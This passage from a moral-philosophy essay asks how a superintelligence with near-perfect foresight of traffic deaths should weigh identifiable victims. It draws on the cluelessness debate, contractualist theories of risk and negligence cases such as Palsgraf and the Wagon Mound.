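For road deaths, q is 0.00005, so the formula gives 100 people in a million. If 30 percent of residents catch flu every winter, the formula gives 42 percent, or 420,000 people who would catch it under one timetable but not the other. A rule might count ten such outcomes, each as common as flu and independent of the rest. The chance that a resident has the same result on all ten under both timetables is 0.58^10, or about 0.4 percent, so a perfect forecast would put nearly the whole city in the affected set.

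A rule that counts only rare disasters over a short period will therefore count few people as affected, even if foresight is perfect. A rule that counts common misfortunes, or follows people for decades, will include most people once foresight is good enough. If the ripples from the timetable change when almost everyone now alive dies, a superintelligence that foresaw all those dates would find that nearly eight billion people had a serious interest at stake.

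These calculations assume determinism. If many events are genuinely random, even complete knowledge gives only probabilities. Shiller imagines two coins, one of which lands heads 98 percent of the time and the other tails 98 percent of the time. Someone tosses one coin until it lands against its bias, then switches to the other, and so on for 100 tosses. The choice of starting coin gives a D of 0.96 for the first toss but only about 0.017 for the last. If people's lives work like this, the timetable would hardly change a distant stranger's odds of living to 80, even as calculated by a decision-maker that knew all the probabilities. D could still be large for events minutes away on the city's roads, because chance has had less time to affect them.

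### Simple cluelessness

Philosophers have mostly approached the problem by asking what follows from our inability to foresee most consequences. In 2000 James Lenman used this inability to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In his story, which Shiller retells, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman a century before the birth of Jesus, and she becomes an ancestor of Hitler. The foreseeable consequences of such an act are a tiny fraction of its actual ones. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, Lenman argues that if consequentialism were true, nobody could tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since people plainly can tell, he concludes that consequentialism is false.

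In *Cluelessness*, Greaves replies that people can judge acts by their expected consequences. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every story in which it does, there is an equally plausible one in which refusing to help her does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so they don't affect which act has the better expected consequences. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. That leaves only foreseeable effects, which she defines as those we have clear overall reason to think more likely under one option than another, however unlikely they are under both. Apart from the threshold, D applies much the same test to each person separately.

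Lenman rejects the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities deserve equal probability when no evidence favours one over another. The principle can contradict itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. If you divide the possibilities into red and not red, the probability that the book is red is one half, but if you divide them into ten colours, it is one in ten. Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle fails but argues that some restricted version must hold, since people rely on one when they bet on an unfamiliar coin or interpret a medical trial. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and harder cases fails too. City hall's problem seems safe from both objections. Accident records give the risk of 1 in 20,000, so nobody has to choose how to divide up the possibilities. Only the evidence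 about A and B must be symmetrical, and city hall knows nothing about Ben that favours either.

Exact symmetry is rare, though. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that helping the old lady makes it more likely that you will befriend her, meet her children or fall in love with her son. He therefore requires only that we have no reason to expect one act's unforeseeable consequences to be substantially better than the other's. The definition of the affected set similarly uses a threshold to exclude small differences in one person's prospects. Without it, tiny differences in probability would put almost everyone in the set from the start.

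The evidence is symmetric, but the effects themselves don't cancel. As Greaves notes, if an act has n independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their sum grows as the square root of n. In Friederich's example, Alice is hurrying to catch a boat and comes to an unmarked fork in the road, with no clue which way the harbour lies. She has no reason to prefer either road, although her choice decides whether she sails. A signpost would be enough to give her one, and a forecast does the same for Ben. Greaves's argument no longer sets aside anyone for whom the forecast breaks the symmetry.

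After a perfect forecast, each of 999,900 residents again has the same risk under A as under B, because the superintelligence knows that the choice makes no difference to whether they die on the roads this year. City hall had assigned them equal risks under the two options because it didn't know who would die.

### Complex cluelessness and bracketing

Clara owns a shop near a bus stop. Timetable A speeds up the buses, which might bring her customers from further away or take her regulars to the supermarket. There are reasons to expect either, and it isn't clear how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. We can't just treat the two outcomes as equally likely, because the reasons to expect more customers aren't symmetrical with the reasons to expect fewer. Greaves's own example is a charity that saves children's lives by distributing mosquito nets. This probably changes the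 size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the change would be good and that it would be bad.

A decision-maker can represent such doubt with a set of probabilities that all fit the evidence, instead of a single probability. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) calls one option determinately better for a person if it is at least as good for her on every probability in the set and better on at least one. If the option is better for her on some probabilities and worse on others, the decision-maker is clueless about her. The paper proposes that the decision-maker should then set her aside, or "bracket" her, and decide based on the people who remain.

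Their main example works like this, with one number changed. A donor can buy nets that are worth 10 units to one child or grant a wish that is worth 1 unit to another. Future people will get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30 percent if the donor grants the wish and anywhere from 20 to 80 percent if she buys nets. Granting the wish has an expected total of 6, while the total for the nets could be anything from −60 to 30. Taking everyone into account, the donor can't say which is better. If she sets future people aside, she compares 10 with 1 and buys the nets. (In the paper the range starts at 30 percent, but then the nets could never be better for future people than the wish, so by its own definition the donor wouldn't be clueless about them.)

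Now suppose a study narrows the range for the nets to between 50 and 60 percent. The expected effect on future people is then between −40 and −25 from the nets and 5 from the wish, so the donor is no longer clueless about them. Future people count in the calculation again, which reverses its result, because the nets now total −30 to −15 and the wish totals 6. Friederich likewise thinks that more evidence in complex cases can completely reverse a judgment about what to do.

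Kollin and colleagues have two versions of the proposal. The bottom-up version sets people aside one at a time, as above. The top-down version looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare the decision-maker can compare. The following case, which uses their numbers, shows why they prefer the top-down version. In it, nobody can assign any probability to whether the summer will be wet or dry.

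| | Clara | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wet summer | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, dry summer | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, wet summer | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, dry summer | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ana does better under A if the summer is wet and under B if it is dry, while the reverse is true for Ben. The bottom-up version counts only Clara and favors A, even though B has the higher total whatever the weather. The top-down version treats all three as one group and favors B.

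*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, which shared second place in a 76-entry competition on cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026), argues that this is a poor reason to reject the bottom-up version. Judging people one at a time suits votes and vetoes, which belong to individuals. But as a test of who is affected, the bottom-up version gives a strange answer here, because it leaves out Ana and Ben, who have far more at stake than Clara. D includes them, since Ana's D and Ben's D are both at least 0.5 whatever the probability of a wet summer. Both are foreseeably affected, though nobody can tell which timetable is better for them.

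New evidence can briefly increase the number of people whom bracketing sets aside. Before anyone studied the buses, Clara's prospects might have looked the same under A and B, and bracketing doesn't set aside people whose prospects are equal. The first study could reveal strong reasons on both sides and make the decision-maker clueless about her. But when evidence only rules out some of the probabilities in the set, every comparison that held on all of them still holds on the rest. The bottom-up version then still counts everyone it counted before and may count more people. The groups that the top-down version can compare stay comparable and may get larger.

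If the superintelligence knew everything, only one probability would remain in the set, and neither version would set anyone aside. Greaves's argument would also have no mirror-image stories to cancel. The superintelligence would know whether the Irish roofer's life goes better under A or B, so it could leave him out only for a reason that doesn't depend on ignorance.

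## Does foreknowledge turn an acceptable risk into an objection?

Suppose, leaving ripple effects aside, that a faster timetable would save every resident five minutes a day and, over the year, kill exactly one person who would otherwise have lived. If nobody knows who, each resident faces an extra risk of one in a million. People take similar risks when they cross a road or swim in the sea, and saving five minutes a day seems worth it. Then the superintelligence works out that the person who will die is Clara, the shopkeeper. It now seems monstrous to go ahead so that everyone else can get home sooner, even though the timetable and its effects are the same as before.

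Someone who accepts the anonymous version but rejects the named one has to either explain why Clara's name matters so much or give up one of the two verdicts.

### Complaints about prospects

Much of the debate takes place within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is right only if the agent can justify it to each person on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects only on her own behalf, so small complaints don't add up. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker who is getting agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and it should do so however many millions are watching. Contractualism therefore protects Clara if her complaint is that she will die, but a complaint that she faces a one-in-a-million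 risk may weigh less than one resident's five minutes a day.

Under ex ante contractualism, people may object only to their prospects, so a complaint against a risk is the complaint against the harm itself, discounted by how unlikely the harm is. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) developed the version that most later writers discuss. In its main example, as *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) presents it, a virus will kill a million children unless a government gives them one of three vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The gamble gives each child, independently, a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of no protection. The selective vaccine fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

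The gamble and the selective vaccine would each leave about 1,000 children to die, but Frick ranks the gamble above the safe vaccine and the selective one below it. He starts with a single child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with one working leg 8 and death 0, the gamble is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child, so the government can tell each of them, including those who die, that it did what was best for her on the evidence it had. It can't say this to the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine was certain to fail. *Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016) argues similarly that many acts, each in the expected interests of a single person, can add up to one act towards a group. Scanlon first took the other side but has since changed his position, and he credits Frick.

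On this view, foreknowledge turns an acceptable risk into an objection. The council may adopt the faster timetable while it doesn't know who the victim will be, but must drop it once it learns that the victim will be Clara.

Rüger's main objection uses a case similar to the traffic case. Suppose that two vaccines would each fail to save 1,000 children, very probably a different 1,000, and that nobody knows which children they are. The government has no reason to prefer either vaccine, so it picks one at random. Before vaccination begins, a recovered database reveals the names of the children the chosen vaccine would fail to save. Frick's view seems to require switching vaccines, since those children now face certain death under the chosen vaccine, while nobody faces more than a small risk from the other. Rüger thinks switching would arbitrarily favour one group over the other, because nothing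 about the vaccines has changed.

A superintelligence would be in the same position if it had cameras on the roads where A causes crashes but not on those where B does. It could name the 50 people who die under A, but for B it would know only the city-wide risk of 1 in 20,000. An ex ante contractualist would want it to choose B, but would want it to choose A if the council had put the cameras on the other roads. Over many such decisions, deaths would shift towards the people whom the system watches least. That is hard to defend as a way of respecting each person, and it counts heavily against choosing according to whether the victims can be named.

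### Deciding as one would with full information

Ex post contractualism counts the complaints that people will have once the outcome is clear. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) reaches a similar position from a principle of rational choice. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind, and a stranger called Teresa can make one of two medicines to treat them both. The equal medicine leaves each boy with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The risky medicine leaves one boy fully sighted and the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each boy has an equal chance of either result. The risky medicine therefore has an expected value of 0.825 for each boy, higher than the equal medicine's 0.8, so it is favoured by the ex ante Pareto principle, on which we should choose whatever has the highest expected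 value for everyone.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the principle here. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she would choose the equal medicine, because raising Bill from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more than raising Adam from 0.8 to 1. (They assume this about the importance of helping the worse off.)
2. If she knew that Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the equal medicine for Adam's sake.
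3. One of these must be true, so she already knows what she would choose with full information, even though she lacks it.
4. She cares about how the medicines will really affect the boys, so her judgment with full information would be better than her judgment without it.
5. She should therefore choose the equal medicine now.

Teresa might tell the boy who loses that a guardian concerned only with his interests would have approved the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardian would have approved only out of ignorance. If Teresa knew that Bill would end up severely impaired, she couldn't defend herself to him by pointing out that his guardian hadn't known.

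The faster timetable fits the argument well. If the council wouldn't kill Clara to save everyone else five minutes a day, it presumably wouldn't kill Ben or any other resident for that either. It therefore knows that it would refuse the timetable whoever the forecast named, and should refuse it now. Somebody already had Clara's objection before the forecast, so the forecast doesn't create it.

The same reasoning gives a different result for A and B. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve add that someone who would be indifferent between two options in every possible state of the world should be indifferent between them now. A and B each kill 50 people, whoever the victims are. A council that gives every death equal weight would be indifferent between A and B if it knew who the victims were, so it should also be indifferent when it doesn't know. Timetable C kills 40 people instead of B's 50, which is better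 whoever they are, so the council should choose C even though it can't name anyone it saves.

The lists might differ in more than their names. If A killed 50 schoolchildren and B killed 50 people in their nineties, many people would care which was chosen. A forecast that revealed this would give the council a reason to prefer B. But the council would only need to learn the victims' ages, and could leave the names sealed.

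### When harm is likely but not certain

The full-information argument works only if the decision-maker would make the same choice in every possible state of the world, a limit Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept. With Adam as the only patient, Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew it would work for him and the equal one if she knew it wouldn't, so she couldn't use their principle to decide.

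The argument often doesn't apply to real traffic decisions, because nobody knows that a faster timetable will kill exactly one person. If each of a million residents independently faced a one-in-a-million risk of dying, there would be a 37 percent chance that nobody died. With full information, the council would want the faster timetable if nobody was going to die and would reject it otherwise.

One version of the ex post view lets us count a victim's complaint in full before we know who she is, but only if we know that someone will be harmed. Steuwer attributes this version to Sophia Reibetanz, who discussed it in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). Steuwer objects that it gives tiny possibilities too much importance. Suppose a coin toss will harm Ana if it lands heads and Ben if it lands tails. Harm isn't guaranteed, because there is a minute chance that the coin will land on its edge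 and harm nobody. That chance surely can't make an otherwise wrongful toss acceptable.

An ex post contractualist could instead discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that nobody is harmed. Steuwer shows that the contractualist's verdict then depends on how many people one decision covers. Suppose every Californian will lose a little finger to a pollutant unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each of 40 million people a one-in-40-million risk of death. If the state decides, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is about 1 percent. The state might have to refuse the chemical while every county could approve it, though each resident would face the same risk either way. Ex post contractualists also have trouble allowing higher speed limits, large building projects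 and air travel, all of which will almost certainly kill someone.

Both views therefore need revision. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes a hybrid that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. Rüger notes that either view could let the general good override individual complaints in extreme cases, but doubts that a theory that needs this help is worth much by itself. Frick concedes that his view needs help of this kind.

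### Named and unnamed victims

People tend to feel a stronger obligation to an identified victim, a particular person in danger, than to a statistical victim, someone they expect to die but cannot identify. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) gives the example of Jessica McClure, whose family received $700,000 in donations after she fell into a Texas well in 1987.

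Frick defends a version of this preference. Jones, a miner, is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but none of the 100 has a complaint as strong as Jones's, so Frick would rescue Jones. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist might agree, since there is only about a 60 percent chance that two or more miners would die because the safety work wasn't done. If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and even Frick thinks his view goes too far in that case.

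A deeper argument concerns whom an act wrongs. Hare (2012) points out in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* that someone who feeds you contaminated meat does wrong and also wrongs you. It is less clear who has been wronged if chance would have picked the victim. In a simplified version of one of Hare's cases, which Steuwer discusses, a rescuer can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and toss a strictly random coin to decide which of two people to save. If she goes north, both southerners die, but there is no fact about which one the coin would have saved. Steuwer replies that each southerner can still complain about losing a 50 percent chance of life. Two such complaints, together with the unequal chances, might justify going south.

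Steuwer thinks it matters whether something has already settled who the victim is, even if nobody knows. Suppose a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. That person is doomed and has a full complaint against releasing the dust. If a truly random roulette wheel will pick the victim instead, the victim is luckless and has a complaint only against a one-in-40-million risk. Steuwer counts people killed in traffic as luckless even if physics is deterministic. A person can choose to toss a coin, but not to toss it with exactly the force that makes it land heads, so Steuwer treats the result as a matter of chance.

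This would put a superintelligence in a different position from the city council. If it could time a red light to a tenth of a second and foresee which collision would follow, setting the light would be very like choosing the exact force of a coin toss. By Steuwer's reasoning, a victim who would have been luckless if the council had set the light might then be doomed if the superintelligence set it. This would hold only for as far ahead as the superintelligence could foresee particular crashes, perhaps an hour, and it would apply to both A's and B's victims.

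The most recent account makes names matter even less. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares pulling the trigger of a revolver aimed at a person, with one bullet in its six chambers, with destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected loss of life is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box. If the box is empty, pulling the trigger would put a real person at risk for the sake of someone who doesn't exist. On this account, a name is useful only as evidence that a complaint belongs to a real person. City hall already knows that 50 living residents will die under A and 50 under B, so learning who they are adds no such evidence.

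### Whose knowledge should count?

Suppose a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but the doctor doesn't know who has which. If she thinks of them by name, their prospects are identical, so the treatment with the better odds seems to be in both their interests. But their interests conflict if she thinks of them as "the patient with x" and "the patient with y". Steuwer, who adapts the case from Anna Mahtani, says the doctor should think of them by disease, because she knows she will be helping one at the other's expense.

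City hall can also describe its residents in two ways. Identified by name, Ben faces the same risk under both timetables. But "the youngest person who will die only under A" is certain to die under A and safe under B, and that person may be Ben. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is not fully defined as it stands. The council sees no conflict between A and B when it checks a list of names, but that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

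A system that knows more than the residents also can't rely on their beliefs. Suppose everyone in the city votes for the faster timetable, the northerners because they expect a southerner to die and the southerners because they expect a northerner to. Mongin (2016) calls agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues that it has no normative standing. If the superintelligence knows that Clara will die, it can't cite her vote as her consent. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve similarly doubt that deferring to badly informed preferences promotes anyone's autonomy. They make an exception for an agent whom people have engaged to pursue their expected interests, but they hold public officials responsible for how people actually fare as well as for their expected interests. A sovereign AI that decides for a whole city is more like an official than like one resident's agent.

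The system should therefore use everything it knows to judge what is at stake. Whether Clara has agreed to anything still depends partly on what she knows. It also matters what the public can check, because residents have little reason to trust a decision based on a secret forecast they can't test.

Knowing something doesn't always require disclosing it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that ignorance can be part of what makes an outcome good, as when someone enjoys a boat race because she doesn't know who will win. Ben might have a better spring if nobody tells him about a danger in June that he can't avoid. If he could avoid it by taking another road, not telling him would be much harder to defend.

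### Declining to look

A superintelligence could return to city hall's position by not computing who will be hurt. Everyone would again face the same risk, as far as the system knew, and it couldn't favour its friends. Frick allows something similar when information is expensive. If only a very costly test could identify the children whom a vaccine will fail, the government may skip the test and tell each child that, given what it could learn at a reasonable cost, the vaccine was very likely to help.

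However, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that if Teresa could easily find out which boy the medicine would harm, without any sacrifice, she obviously should. If she chose not to, she couldn't excuse herself to Bill by saying she hadn't known, because she would have chosen her ignorance with a good idea of what she was avoiding. A superintelligence that already simulates the traffic might need very little extra computing to find out who would be harmed. The surveillance could take away much of residents' privacy, which may be a good reason not to look, but that reason has nothing to do with giving them equal chances.

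If A and B are the only options and their victims are alike, knowing the victims' names gives the system no reason to choose one option over the other, so it loses nothing by not looking. But knowing the names creates new options, such as warning people. Suppose the system could run A and warn the 50 people at risk, and four in five of them could avoid the danger. Leaving aside the warnings' own ripple effects, A would then kill 10 people, and refusing to look would result in 40 more deaths. Ignorance would do the most harm at the junction itself, moments before a crash that a red light could prevent.

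Choosing without knowing who the victims are is easier to defend. Steuwer notes that a victim's name, looks or tastes are morally irrelevant and can distort a decision. The system could compare how many people each option harms, and how badly, while hiding their identities from the part that makes the choice, much as examiners mark papers without seeing the students' names. After the choice is made, it could use the names to send warnings.

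### Drawing lots

The superintelligence could also look at both lists and toss a coin to choose between A and B. Each of the 100 people would then have a 50 percent chance of dying, and 50 people would die whichever way the coin fell.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe two explanations of why equal chances might be fairer. One is that equal chances prevent favouritism. Teresa doesn't need a lottery for that, because everyone knows she is impartial, but a superintelligence whose motives nobody can inspect might need one. The other is that a chance is itself worth something, so a person who loses a fair draw has at least had her share. John Broome makes the related point, which Steuwer adopts, that someone who loses out has a stronger complaint if she never had a chance of winning. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't say whether chances have this value, but they show that their argument can accommodate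 it. Teresa only has to include "had an equal chance" in her description of how each boy fares. If chances have this value, tossing a coin between A and B is better than choosing A, whoever is on the lists.

When the totals are unequal, a lottery raises the expected number of deaths. A coin toss between B and C leads to 45 deaths on average, compared with 40 if the system chooses C. A weighted lottery could give each group a chance of being spared in proportion to its size. If nobody was on both lists, the system would choose C five times in nine, and the average would be about 44.4 deaths. It is hard to see how a few people's brief chance of survival could be worth more than four lives.

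It might also be hard for a superintelligence to hold a real lottery. If it can predict how the coin will land, it knows before the toss who will die. Steuwer points out that a draw won by whoever has the earliest birthday gives nobody a real chance, even if no one knows the birthdays, because the winner is already settled. The system would need a source of randomness that it couldn't predict, and would have to commit to the result.

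Another old worry is that the tossing would never end. Once the coin has landed, people's chances are unequal again, so a believer in equal chances seems to need another toss. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2010) mentions the reply that chances need to be equal only at one relevant time. The traffic may already have been a fair draw. If so, the coin would be the sort of needless second lottery that Rüger objects to. But if the past had already fixed who the victims would be, the equal risk of 1 in 20,000 reflected only the council's ignorance, and an unpredictable coin would give the victims their first chance of being spared.

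A fair draw doesn't make every later act acceptable. Steuwer discusses a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't vouch for it, about an air base where only one crew in four survived its missions. An alternative plan would have chosen half of the pilots by lot to fly with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, while the rest stayed safe. The plan would have doubled everyone's chance of survival, but the base rejected it. Steuwer's explanation is that each act must be justifiable when someone performs it. After the draw, the commanders would have been sending particular men to certain death. The base could avoid this by keeping its existing missions, in which nobody was certain to die. A superintelligence with a complete list for each timetable has no such alternative unless its warnings work.

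### Fifty names against fifty names

Once it has both lists, the superintelligence knows of 50 people with a complaint against A and 50 with an equally strong complaint against B. It knows whom to warn and protect, and to whom it owes an explanation, but it doesn't yet have a reason to think that either timetable is worse.

Suppose that A also gets everyone home five minutes sooner. Steuwer reports Frances Kamm's view that when we can save only one of two lives, we shouldn't choose between them just because one choice would also cure somebody's sore throat. By the same reasoning, five minutes shouldn't decide which 50 people live. But if the council must also decide as it would with full information, it could never choose a timetable for its shorter journeys, because every timetable changes who dies. Nor could anyone else choose between two acts for the sake of a small benefit if their ripple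 effects change who dies. That is very hard to believe, which suggests that small benefits may break a tie between equal lists of victims, even though they could never justify killing Clara when the alternative kills nobody.

Ben's complaint against A is therefore real, but it isn't enough to rule A out, because someone else has the same complaint against B. If one such complaint were enough, the superintelligence could run neither timetable.

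## Does it matter how an effect reaches a person?

Suppose that at half past five one evening, the superintelligence must either switch the city's traffic lights to a new timetable (A) or leave them on the old one (B). It can foresee the next forty minutes on the roads. Under A, Ana gets through a light that would have stopped her under B. A bus driver lets her merge, so a passenger gets off the bus a few seconds later than under B and bumps into a friend. They talk for two minutes before the friend drives off. A van waits for him to pull out, and because of that delay it reaches a junction at ten past six, just as Ben rides across, and kills him. Under B, Ben gets home. Nobody in the chain drives badly or wishes anyone harm, and the system can't change the lights again before the crash.

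Ben loses as much as he would if the system dropped a girder on him. If he has less to complain about, it must be because of how the effect reaches him. Lawyers and philosophers have several tests based on the route from an act to a person. A test that excluded long, innocent chains like this one would keep the set of affected people small, however far ahead the superintelligence could foresee effects.

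### What a careful person would notice

*Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (Cardozo, 1928) is the best-known case in American negligence law. Two railroad guards were helping a running man board a train when they knocked a small parcel, wrapped in newspaper, from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded on the rails. The shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform, and they injured a passenger called Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled against her, four to three. Cardozo wrote for the majority that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." In his view, the guards may have been careless with the parcel, but they had not wronged Palsgraf, because nothing about it warned them of danger to a woman standing far away.

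Cardozo worried that the opposite rule would demand too much foresight. Someone who jostles his neighbour in a crowd might set off a bomb that the neighbour is secretly carrying. If the jostler wronged the people at the edge of the crowd, everyone would have a duty to foresee such accidents, and human nature would have to change before "prevision so extravagant" could become the normal standard.

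City hall is in much the same position as the guards. It must run its lights carefully for the sake of everyone on the roads, but it can't perceive any risk to Ben under A that he doesn't also face under B. The superintelligence can, because for forty minutes it has the extravagant foresight that Cardozo thought too much to ask of people. So it owes Ben a duty that city hall doesn't, even though the chain of events is the same in both cases.

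English and Australian law reached a similar test through a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour. In October 1951, the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil, which spread to a wharf about 600 feet away. The wharf's manager stopped his welders, made enquiries, concluded that the oil wouldn't burn in the open, and let them start again. Two days after the spill, molten metal from the wharf set fire to cotton waste floating on debris. The oil then caught fire, and the blaze badly damaged the wharf. After hearing scientific and other evidence, the trial judge found that the ship's operators couldn't reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

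Under a 1921 decision known as *Polemis*, they would have been liable despite this ignorance. In that case dockworkers let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The court made the ship's charterers pay for all the direct results of the carelessness, foreseeable or not. In *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd*, Viscount Simonds (1961) rejected that approach for the Privy Council, the court in London that then heard Australian appeals. ICLR's summary of the case, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Co Ltd* (1961), gives foreseeability of the consequences as "the effective test of liability". The wharf's owners lost their claim in negligence.

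A second case over the same fire, decided by the Privy Council in 1966, showed how much this test depends on what people know. The claimants owned two ships that had also burned. The wharf's owners had little reason to argue that anyone could have foreseen the fire, because their own welders had started it. The shipowners were free to argue this, and their evidence persuaded the court that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk. This time the *Wagon Mound*'s operators lost. The oil had reached the flames by the same route in both cases, and only the finding about what an engineer should have known differed.

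An older case that Simonds discusses, *Sharp v. Powell* (1872), suggests that a superintelligence couldn't ask to be judged by what an ordinary person would foresee. A man washed a van in the street in very cold weather. The water ran towards a drain about 25 yards away, but the drain was blocked by ice, so the water spread over the road and froze. A horse slipped on the ice and broke its leg. The van's owner didn't have to pay, because nobody showed that he knew about the blocked drain. But the Chief Justice added that a person is liable for unusual consequences if he knows, or could reasonably find out, that existing conditions are likely to cause them. A superintelligence that watches every drain in the city would know which ones were blocked. It would be perverse to let it kill Ben because a less observant driver or official wouldn't have foreseen the crash.

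So foreseeability has kept liability narrow mainly because people foresee so little. A superintelligence would owe a duty to everyone it foresaw putting in enough danger. That would include the Irish roofer if the superintelligence could work out how the lights affect his weather and the change did him some harm.

Owing Ben a duty doesn't settle what the system should do. In negligence law, a person can foresee an injury and still act reasonably, for example if every alternative is at least as dangerous.

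### Ripples in a pond

In his dissent from Cardozo's opinion, Judge William Andrews thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to take unreasonable risks. Someone who speeds down Broadway does wrong even if he misses the next car by an inch. Anyone he does injure may complain, including a person he had no reason to think was in danger.

Andrews realised that this would make people responsible for almost everything that follows from a careless act. When a boy throws a stone into a pond, the ripples alter the pond's history forever, and "only omniscience can say" how great their influence is. Courts therefore hold people responsible only for harm their act proximately caused. Andrews admitted that this limit was "practical politics", not logic. Judges decline to follow events beyond a certain point for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice. In New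 York, if sparks from a railroad set fire to a man's haystack, and the haystack set fire to both his house and his neighbour's, the railroad had to pay for his house but not his neighbour's.

Andrews suggested questions to help a judge find the point. Was the act a substantial factor in the result? Did too many other causes intervene? How far apart were the act and the result in time and space? Could a prudent person have foreseen the connection? He imagined a driver who carelessly hits a car that, unknown to him, is full of dynamite. Ten blocks away, a nursemaid jumps at the noise and drops a baby. Andrews would deny the baby damages because the injury is too remote, even though the crash caused it.

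Ben's death may be remote in this sense too. It happens forty minutes after the light changes and some miles away, with a bus driver, a passenger, her friend and a van driver in between. But Andrews cared about distance mainly because other causes are more likely to intervene over longer distances and make the effect harder to trace. He compared an act's effects to brown swamp water that flows into a clear creek and runs alongside the clear water until the two mix and nobody can tell them apart. A superintelligence could trace an act's effects further than people can.

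The remaining reasons are convenience and public policy. A court has good reasons to refuse a million claims about one traffic light, and nobody could drive or run a business if they might have to pay for everything that followed. Those reasons justify limiting who can sue afterwards, but they give the superintelligence much less reason to ignore a death it foresees when choosing what to do.

Andrews's rule also applies only to careless acts, and running traffic lights on a sensible timetable isn't careless. A judge can't trace the consequences of a wrong until someone has decided whether the deaths under A make A unreasonable. So the superintelligence can't use his rule to decide whether Ben's death counts against A.

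### When someone else's choice comes between

Nearly every ripple effect passes through other people's decisions. If each of those decisions ended the superintelligence's responsibility for what followed, it would be responsible only for how its traffic lights affected the first driver.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré give the classic account of when a later choice breaks the chain of causation in *Causation in the Law* (1959). On their view, a free and informed act breaks the chain if the person acting means to bring about the harm. Suppose a man drops a lighted cigarette in some bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames into a forest, he caused the forest fire, but if the flames are about to go out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

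Nobody in Ben's case acts in this way. The bus driver and the two friends act freely, but they don't know that a crash will follow and don't intend one. On Hart and Honoré's account, they are more like the breeze than the stranger with the petrol.

Hart and Honoré also think that a coincidence can break the chain. They count two events as a coincidence only if they are very unlikely to occur together and nobody has contrived it. If a man knocks someone down, and at that moment a tree happens to fall on the victim and kill him, the attacker has caused the bruises but not the death. If the attacker could see the tree falling when he knocked his victim down under it, he could hardly call the death a coincidence. Ben's meeting with the van looks like a coincidence, but the superintelligence's case lies somewhere between these two. It doesn't choose A in order to bring Ben and the van together,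 but it knows that they will meet, so the meeting isn't unlikely given what it knows.

In another version of the story, the delay makes Ben miss a bus, and a man who has long wanted to kill him finds him alone at the stop and kills him. The killer's act is free, informed and intended. Does it still break the chain of causation if the superintelligence predicted it?

Hart and Honoré would say that predicting an act doesn't make it less free. You may be almost certain that an honest friend will return your wallet, but it is still her choice. So they would still attribute the killing to the killer. But they accept that people can be responsible for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm. In an English case from 1948, a decorator left a house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The decorator had to pay because the householder had relied on him to keep thieves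 out.

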